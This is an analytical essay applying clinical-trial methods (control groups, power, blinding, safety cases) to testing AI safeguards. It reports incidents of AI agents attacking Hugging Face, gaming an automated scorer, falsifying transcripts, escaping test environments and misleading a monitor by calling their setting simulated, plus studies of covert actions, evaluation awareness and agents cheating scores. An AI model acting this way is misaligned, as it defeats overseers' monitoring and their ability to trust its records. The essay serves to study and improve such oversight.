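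OpenAI has tested some of its safeguards on records of the incident and reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This resembles running a deterioration score on last year's patients, and it has similar limits. OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it does not report a false alarm rate. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the on-call staff let the test continue.

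*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers found during a total of six days at OpenAI. Two work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

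OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal, but Wijk and colleagues, who are outside researchers, concluded that most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If so, hiding the solutions would not remove the motive. The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, whereas OpenAI states that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This disagreement matters because OpenAI uses such records to test its monitors. The researchers' investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned changes.

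### Anthropic's account of its own changes

On 30 July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models should have had no internet connection, but an error in an outside partner's test environment left one open. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the changes the company made over the following month. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier kinds of training. It also built a classifier, a program that sorts actions as acceptable or suspicious, to block escape attempts as they happen. Partners must now check that a test environment is sealed and that every task has a solution.

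Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April. An environment is a simulated task together with the rules for rewarding the model. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its environments for faults, such as rewarding a model that cheated, and reinstated them only after repairing them. It acknowledges that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer.

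Anthropic suspects that its quality control of training environments prevented worse incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked. This is good evidence that flawed training can produce the behaviour, but it does not show how many incidents the quality control prevented. Without quality control, Anthropic's models would have trained on a mixture of good and flawed environments, rather than on such a high concentration of flawed ones.

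The August account contains no plan for measuring whether incidents fall. In September, Anthropic published a longer investigation that tested some of the changes. The new blocking classifier reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the most serious incident. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

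The investigation also shows how much a count of incidents depends on the search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, its staff found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, had criticised the company in a letter because an incident in April went undetected for roughly three months, and the January incident went undetected for about seven. Before July, Anthropic could have reported no known incidents, but that would have been weak evidence that none had happened.

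Even with a complete count, a few months without an incident would be weak evidence that the changes worked, as it was for the coloured bands. If the changes made no difference and incidents continued at a rate of four in about seven months, there would still be about an 18 per cent chance of three months without one. That chance would be higher if the company ran fewer risky tests during those months, so the company would do better to count incidents per thousand test runs. According to The Decoder, METR wants all AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

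### Fewer undesired replies in sensitive conversations

People sometimes tell ChatGPT that they are thinking of suicide, or describe beliefs that suggest psychosis. In October 2025, OpenAI updated its default model, GPT-5, to recognise distress, avoid confirming delusions and direct people to help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that replies that did not fully comply with the company's own written guidelines became 65 to 80 per cent less common. OpenAI had reviewed those guidelines with outside experts.

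OpenAI measured the change in three ways. It estimated the rate of undesired replies in recent live conversations and compared it with the rate for the August version of GPT-5. It also had psychiatrists and psychologists grade more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. Finally, it used automated grading on sets of more than 1,000 test conversations to compare the new model with the previous GPT-5.

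| Subject of the conversation | Live use: fall in undesired replies | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies (number graded) | Automated tests: compliant replies, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% (677) | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% (507) | 50% to 97% |

The measured improvement depends on the method. In the automated tests on psychosis and mania, undesired replies fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a drop of 89 per cent, but clinicians found a drop of 39 per cent. The gap may arise partly because the comparison models and conversations differed, and partly because OpenAI trained the new model to follow the guidelines it used for grading. The same doubt applies to the scores of English hospital investigators under their new framework.

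The clinicians are the most independent of the three checks, though they were working with OpenAI. Any two of them reached the same verdict on a reply 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Agreement of 74 per cent would give a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.5 if each clinician marked half the replies as undesired, but only about 0.2 if each marked a fifth.

The figures from live use come closest to ordinary conditions, but they are a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed to the fall. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. Users may also have changed what they wrote, and the company warns that its measurements may change as its methods improve. The announcement omits the starting rate, so readers can't work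 out how many fewer people received undesired replies after the 65 per cent fall. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in ten of them used to receive an undesired reply, a 65 per cent fall would mean about 98 fewer people per million receiving one each week, compared with about ten fewer if the starting rate was one in a hundred.

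These people would be spared an undesired reply, but not necessarily harm. A reply can fail the guidelines by omitting a helpline number or by encouraging someone to die, and the published totals do not separate the two. They also do not show what users did after the conversation. As with the calls under Martha's Rule, the number of lives saved depends on what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI has good reason to prefer the new replies even without that evidence, since it is plainly wrong for a model to confirm a frightened person's delusions. But the figures measure only replies, so a different study would be needed to show that the changes reduced suicides.

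OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates that help the model notice danger as it builds up, including short notes carried over from earlier conversations. In internal tests with long conversations, safe replies improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of possible harm to others. Again, OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the first result could mean a rise from 60 to 90 per cent or from 20 to 30. OpenAI also checked for a side effect, which many hospital studies don't do, and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

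### Training against covert behaviour

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) reports one of the clearest controlled comparisons so far. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked on it with OpenAI. The researchers looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. They then compared each trained model with its original version on 26 kinds of test that differed from the training material.

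Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. Regression to the mean and secular trends cannot explain these falls, because both versions of each model faced the same tests. However, the models' chains of thought often mentioned that a situation looked like a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, made covert actions less common, so they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the falls.

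An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20 per cent of the situations it does not identify as tests, and in 2 per cent of those it does. If it identifies 40 per cent of tests, its measured rate is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2, or 12.8 per cent. If training only makes it better at spotting tests, so that it identifies 95 per cent of them, the measured rate falls by more than three quarters, to 2.9 per cent, even though the model behaves exactly as before in situations it does not identify as tests. A similar problem arises when nurses take extra care in front of an observer, but an observer can stay on the ward until they get used to her.

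Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In September 2026, Anthropic simulated the conditions of its most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for that incident, took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. It might behave better in a setting it believed to be real, so the simulation could overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 had wrongly reached the same conclusion during the actual incident. Anthropic is therefore unsure how far its results apply outside the simulation.

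### A measure that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's investigation also describes a comparison that led the company to a wrong decision. Anthropic had made training environments in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and a second without them, and it also penalised the second for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more useful, so Anthropic released it.

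Anthropic now believes with reasonable confidence that removing the environments was a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model saved halfway through training and trained it further on a wider set of these environments. They scored biased reasoning, such as explaining away signs that a target was real, from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The halfway copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the retrained copy 2.8.

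The difference between the two versions was within the usual variation, but, as in a small hospital trial, the environments could still have had an effect large enough to matter. Anthropic had better evidence about usefulness than about safety. The two versions also differed in more than one way, so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the environments. The later experiment supports the view that this kind of training helps, at least in simulations, although it used 12 scenarios designed to provoke the problem, and an AI model graded the results.

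### Automated researchers and ten kinds of failure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent safety measures. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, invented facts and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the score to plan the next attempt. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

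The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score it closed:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 60 to 90 per cent has closed three quarters of the gap to 100 per cent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only some of the tests. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

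Several features of the study would improve a hospital evaluation too. Before training, each agent had to write down its method and reasons, which it could not change after seeing the result. The researchers kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents, and the top-ranked method improved on the original model in all ten hidden tests. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size, and mostly did well in simulated conversations that played no part in choosing them. When agents worked towards only one test, their gains did not carry over to others, which suggests that relying on a single score is risky for any developer.

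The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to a summary by Anthropic, where two of the three authors worked. The summary also compares the agents' methods with proposals from 28 human safety researchers. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent ahead of the best human proposal, according to the same summary, which would mean that the best human proposal closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

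The conditions were also unequal. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not test and revise it, while the agents learned from roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people. They add that picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the result, just as picking the five worst wards exaggerates their falls. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. The study does show that agents can produce promising methods for about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 paid to each person.

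In 39 of 1,601 records (2.4 per cent), a monitor found agents cheating, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance, or by imitating the test in the training data. The researchers excluded these attempts, but the monitor was the same model as the agents and may have missed others.

In an early attempt on a much larger system, a weaker Claude model worked for 60 hours on a version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. These scores cover only the ten failures, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The study suggests that developers can now improve test scores quickly, which makes it more important to know whether the tests predict behaviour in ordinary use.

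### From tests to ordinary use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. It also concludes that safeguards are improving, although people can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

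A randomised trial on live users would avoid some of these problems, because the conversations would be real and the two groups would use the system in the same weeks. OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations do not come from such a trial, and the laboratory studies did not involve live users. Even a trial would mostly measure what happened in the conversation, unless the developer could find out what happened to people afterwards.

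Developers also need to check that a safeguard is running. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company left these filters off for part of its traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The lapse may have harmed nobody, but testing how well the filters recognise dangerous requests could not have revealed it. Someone had to check which conversations were passing through the filters, just as the pharmacist has to open the drug cupboard to see whether the vials carry their bands.

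## Which clinical methods carry over to AI development

Most clinical methods would work for testing whether a filter stops a chatbot from encouraging users to harm themselves, and some would work better than they do on a ward. Unlike the hospital with the coloured bands, the developer can run the chatbot with and without the filter at the same time and has a record of every conversation. However, these methods cannot measure how well a safety measure protects against a disaster that has never happened.

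### Control groups and random assignment

A developer can easily arrange a concurrent control group by leaving the filter off for some users and comparing the two groups over the same weeks. OpenAI's before-and-after figures on sensitive conversations had no such group. If the developer thinks it wrong to leave anyone without the filter, it can compare the new filter with the old one. It can also switch the new filter on in stages, in random order, as in a stepped-wedge trial. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run experiments on how AI changes human performance. One of them called staggered releases an underused opportunity.

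Random assignment takes more thought, because the developer has to choose whether to assign conversations or users. Assigning conversations gives the largest sample, but a user blocked by the filter in one conversation can open another and get the version without it. Assigning users is usually better, because each person always gets the same version. The developer then has to allow for clustering, as in a trial that randomises hospital wards, because one person's conversations tend to be alike.

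Some safety measures are part of a model's training, so the developer cannot switch them on for one user at a time. To test such a measure, the developer could train several copies of the model with it and several without. Several of each are needed because two training runs with the same method give slightly different results. If the measure improves a safety score by one standard deviation of the variation between runs, the developer needs about 16 runs with the measure and 16 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. That may be affordable for small models. For the largest, a developer may have only one run with the measure and one without, as Anthropic did when it compared two versions of Mythos 5 and dropped a measure that it later wished it had kept.

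### Blinded grading and registration in advance

Graders who know which version produced a reply may rate the new one more favourably. The developer can blind them by removing the version labels and mixing the replies before grading, although this fails if the filter leaves an obvious mark, such as a helpline number at the end of every reply. The developer can also blind users by not telling them which version they have. This was often impossible in the experiments that Paskov and colleagues discussed, because those experiments compared people who had AI with people who did not. A trial on live users also reduces the chance that the model will detect a test and behave differently.

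Registering the plan in advance takes little effort, and AI developers need it at least as much as hospitals do. A developer can calculate hundreds of measures from the same conversations in an afternoon, and about one in 20 will differ significantly between the groups even if the filter does nothing. But a public plan might help someone misuse the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register, with restricted access and an independent review of the method before researchers collect any data.

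### Staged release, stopping rules and surveillance

Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds of patients, then thousands, and have to justify each step. AI developers have begun to do something similar. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to outside users. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage.

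Early stages of deployment can catch failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In August 2026, it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

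A small stage of a release reliably reveals only common failures. If 1,000 employees have 100 conversations each, they will see a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 about ten times. They have only a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one conversation in a million, but a chatbot that has a million conversations a day after release would produce it about once a day. Employees are also unlikely to use the chatbot as a frightened teenager or a criminal would.

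In many clinical trials, an independent committee examines interim results and can recommend stopping early. Its stopping rule must account for repeated testing, which raises the chance of a false positive. If a developer compares two identical versions every day for 20 days at the 5 per cent significance level, there is about a 25 per cent chance of finding a significant difference on at least one day. OpenAI has a kind of stopping rule for its own research, under which staff should pause an activity if they cannot quickly show that a severe alert is false. Unlike the members of an independent committee, these staff work for the company running the project.

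After releasing a model, a developer can search all the conversations it stores, whereas a hospital often depends on the small share of incidents that staff report. But the developer cannot see what happens to users after the conversation. If it publishes the model for others to run, it may not see the conversations either.

### A harm in one conversation in 10,000

Suppose the model encourages self-harm in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the filter might halve that. With 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent significance level, the formula for trials that assign individuals gives

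n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.00005) / 0.00005²,

or about 470,000 conversations per arm. A chatbot with a million conversations a day could supply both arms in a day. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would need 47 years to reach the same total.

Assigning users instead of conversations makes the trial larger. If each user has 20 conversations during the trial and the intracluster correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, so the developer needs 1.95 times as many conversations. That is about 920,000 per arm, from 46,000 users, which is still feasible for a large chatbot.

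Finding the harmful conversations among so many is harder. Nobody can read them all, so the developer would use software to pick out suspicious ones. Suppose the software catches every real case but also flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. In the trial with 470,000 conversations per arm, it would flag about 517 without the filter and 494 with it, so halving the harm would reduce the number of flags by less than 5 per cent. Blinded graders would therefore have to read the thousand or so flagged conversations. If the software missed half of the real cases, the trial would need twice as many conversations.

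Developers cannot use controlled trials to test safeguards against catastrophes, even with more users. If a rare harm occurs with probability p per conversation, a trial needs about 47/p conversations per arm to detect a safeguard that halves the risk. However rare the harm is, about 47 cases will therefore occur in the comparison group and about 24 in the group with the safeguard. A developer might justify that many cases if the harm is a bad reply, but not if it is an engineered epidemic.

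If the catastrophe has never occurred, both arms of a trial will probably record none, so the developer cannot tell a perfect safeguard from a useless one. By the rule of three, a billion conversations without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of three per billion. Developers can instead count warning signs, such as agents' attempts to escape a sealed environment. But these are process measures, and nobody has yet shown how closely they track the risk of a catastrophe.

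### Why AI is harder to test than a ward

Paskov and colleagues interviewed people about experiments in biology, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. The experiments had a median of 110 participants. The researchers identified nine methodological problems and judged how specific each was to language models. They placed only one, that the model can change during the study, in the most specific category. The other eight have precedents in ordinary trials, though AI often makes them worse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the list may omit problems that developers know well.

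One interviewee noticed that a public model was refusing more requests, though it was supposedly unchanged, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If such a change reaches everyone in a trial at the same time, the trial can still give a fair result, but for a changing product. If it reaches only some of them, the result is hard to interpret. A developer testing its own filter can freeze the model for both groups. Outside researchers need the developer to do this, or at least to tell them when something changes.

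Users blocked by one model can also turn to another. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions, and a new filter stops 90 of them. If 60 of those 90 get the instructions from another company's model, the filter has kept the instructions from only 30 people, but the developer's records show a 90 per cent reduction.

Unlike nurses using coloured bands, some users of AI systems try to defeat the safety measure. They keep trying after the trial ends, and they can publish whatever works. A filter that stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests in a two-week trial may therefore stop far fewer a month later, even though the trial result was correct at the time. Researchers also cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who may be less motivated or patient. Repeated attacks by hired specialists, before and after release, would show whether a filter still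 works, but would not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

Finally, failures in copies of one model are not independent. The copies have learned the same behaviour, so a situation that makes one fail may make thousands fail. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were also exchanging messages, so treating them as 700 separate failures would produce a confidence interval that was far too narrow. Counting them as one incident would be closer to the truth. For the same reason, a billion uneventful conversations offer less reassurance than the rule of three suggests. Many copies could fail on the same day in a new situation that none of those conversations contained.

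### Amateurs in a biology laboratory

Some people fear that AI models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the models help with the laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The participants received no instructions for the experiments, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

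Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so the models may have helped a little. But the researchers had designed the trial assuming that 19 per cent of people would succeed without AI. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

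The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore provides evidence against a fivefold increase, but not against a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect large enough to raise safety concerns. Computer-based tests can suggest a greater risk. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In one of these studies, AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate, but they did not have to keep cells alive for weeks.

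Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial measured the hazard from models with their safety filters switched off, so it cannot show whether those filters work. To find out, they would have needed a third group that used the same models with the filters on. Even this would probably have taught them little, because the trial did not detect any advantage from the models that the filters could reduce. If the models had tripled the success rate, the third group could have shown how much of that increase the filters prevented. The researchers would still have needed to test people who deliberately try to get around the filters, and to count how often the filters blocked legitimate biologists.

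The trial also had some of the problems that Paskov and colleagues describe. The AI group received two newer models partway through, one of them in the final week. The researchers blocked AI websites on the other group's laptops, but four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI occasionally. Models have also improved so much since mid-2025 that the result offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

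### Guidelines for randomised trials of AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by Gipiškis and colleagues, sets out 33 guidelines for trials of how AI affects the people who use it. Under these guidelines, researchers should register their plan, fix the model version, check whether the control group is using AI, and report the size of each effect with a confidence interval. CONSORT-AI already covers some of this for medical trials but has less guidance on problems such as a control group that uses AI without permission. The guidelines also include a template for stating results, in which researchers must name the people studied, the comparison, the period and the measured change, so a general claim such as "our model is now safer" would not fit.

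For new claims about cause and effect, the guidelines lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Suppose developers test 1,000 safeguards, of which 100 work, in trials with 80 per cent power. The trials will detect 80 of those that work. At the 0.05 threshold, about 22 of the 900 useless safeguards will also appear to reduce harm, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes will be false. At 0.005, only about two useless safeguards will appear to reduce harm, making up less than 3 per cent of the apparent successes.

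Vaccaro and colleagues would keep the significance threshold at 0.05 but raise the power to at least 95 per cent, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also reject "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, and recommend an equivalence test, which shows whether the effect lies within limits that researchers set beforehand.

The stricter standards would be affordable for the filter trial, if the developer assigned conversations:

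| Significance threshold | Power | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 470,000 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 800,000 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 780,000 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 1,190,000 |

The recommendation on power matters most in a trial of a hazard, where the worse mistake is to miss it, while the worse mistake in a trial of a safeguard is to trust one that does not work, which is a reason for the stricter threshold. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for registered trials with more than 1,000 participants per group, but a trial of that size may still be too small to detect rare harm. With 1,000 conversations per group, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would probably not appear at all.

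Some researchers doubt that significance tests belong in this field. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's work, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. OpenAI now requires a review before a model can move to the next stage, which makes this position harder to defend than it was in 2025. Detailed description still helps explain a result, as process evaluations do in hospitals. Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines leads to better research.

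### Safety cases for harm too rare to count

When a harm is too rare to count, a developer can still explain why it expects the harm not to happen, and let others look for mistakes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. The developer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence.

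For a training run that involves hacking, the main claim might be that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer could support this with three smaller claims:

- the agents cannot reach the internet;
- a monitor will notice if they do;
- staff will then stop them before they cause damage.

The developer can test all three without waiting for a disaster. It can have other models attack the sealed environment, run the monitor on records of past incidents, and hold unannounced drills for staff.

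On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". The paper's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and how to investigate incidents in which a model behaves against its developer's intentions. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

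One objection is that a safety case can make several weak defences look like a strong one. Suppose each of the three defences in the example fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. But if one attempt in 1,000 involves an agent that can escape, fool the monitor and mislead the staff, the true risk is about a thousand times higher, and testing each defence separately would not reveal this.

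The evidence may also go out of date. OpenAI concedes that it will be difficult to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. A test in which one model failed to escape from a sealed environment is only weak evidence that a more capable model would also fail.

The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that those involved had assumed it was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They had missed the danger that caused the fire.

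Even so, a safety case is better than a discussion in which nobody writes down what would have to be true for the system to be safe. A reader can pick out the weakest claim and ask for a better test of it. This helps only if the reader is free to disagree with the company and has access to the evidence.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Developers still do much of the checking themselves. OpenAI proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set level of capability, the Greek technology publication InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026. The proposal did not say how this would be enforced. OpenAI also published figures on its models' progress as a step towards a common measure, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

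One possible answer is to let outsiders work inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded independent evaluators. Anthropic pledged to admit them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 23 September, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reported that there was still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation. In its November account of how it reviews models, OpenAI named its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as bodies that might examine or oversee its decisions. Both may be useful, but neither is independent in the way a clinical trial's monitoring committee should be.

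Embedded evaluators could do jobs that outsiders often do in clinical trials, such as keeping the list of which users have the filter, checking the grading, and applying the stopping rule. They could also stay long enough to see whether a repair works, unlike the outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

Evaluators who work inside a company may come to share the developers' assumptions, and a company that pays them or controls their access can penalise them for criticism. The terms of the arrangement therefore matter more than where the evaluators work. They need to see raw records, including those the company has not chosen to show them. They also need to be free to publish their findings without its approval, because otherwise they may be able to report a failed safeguard only to the company that built it.
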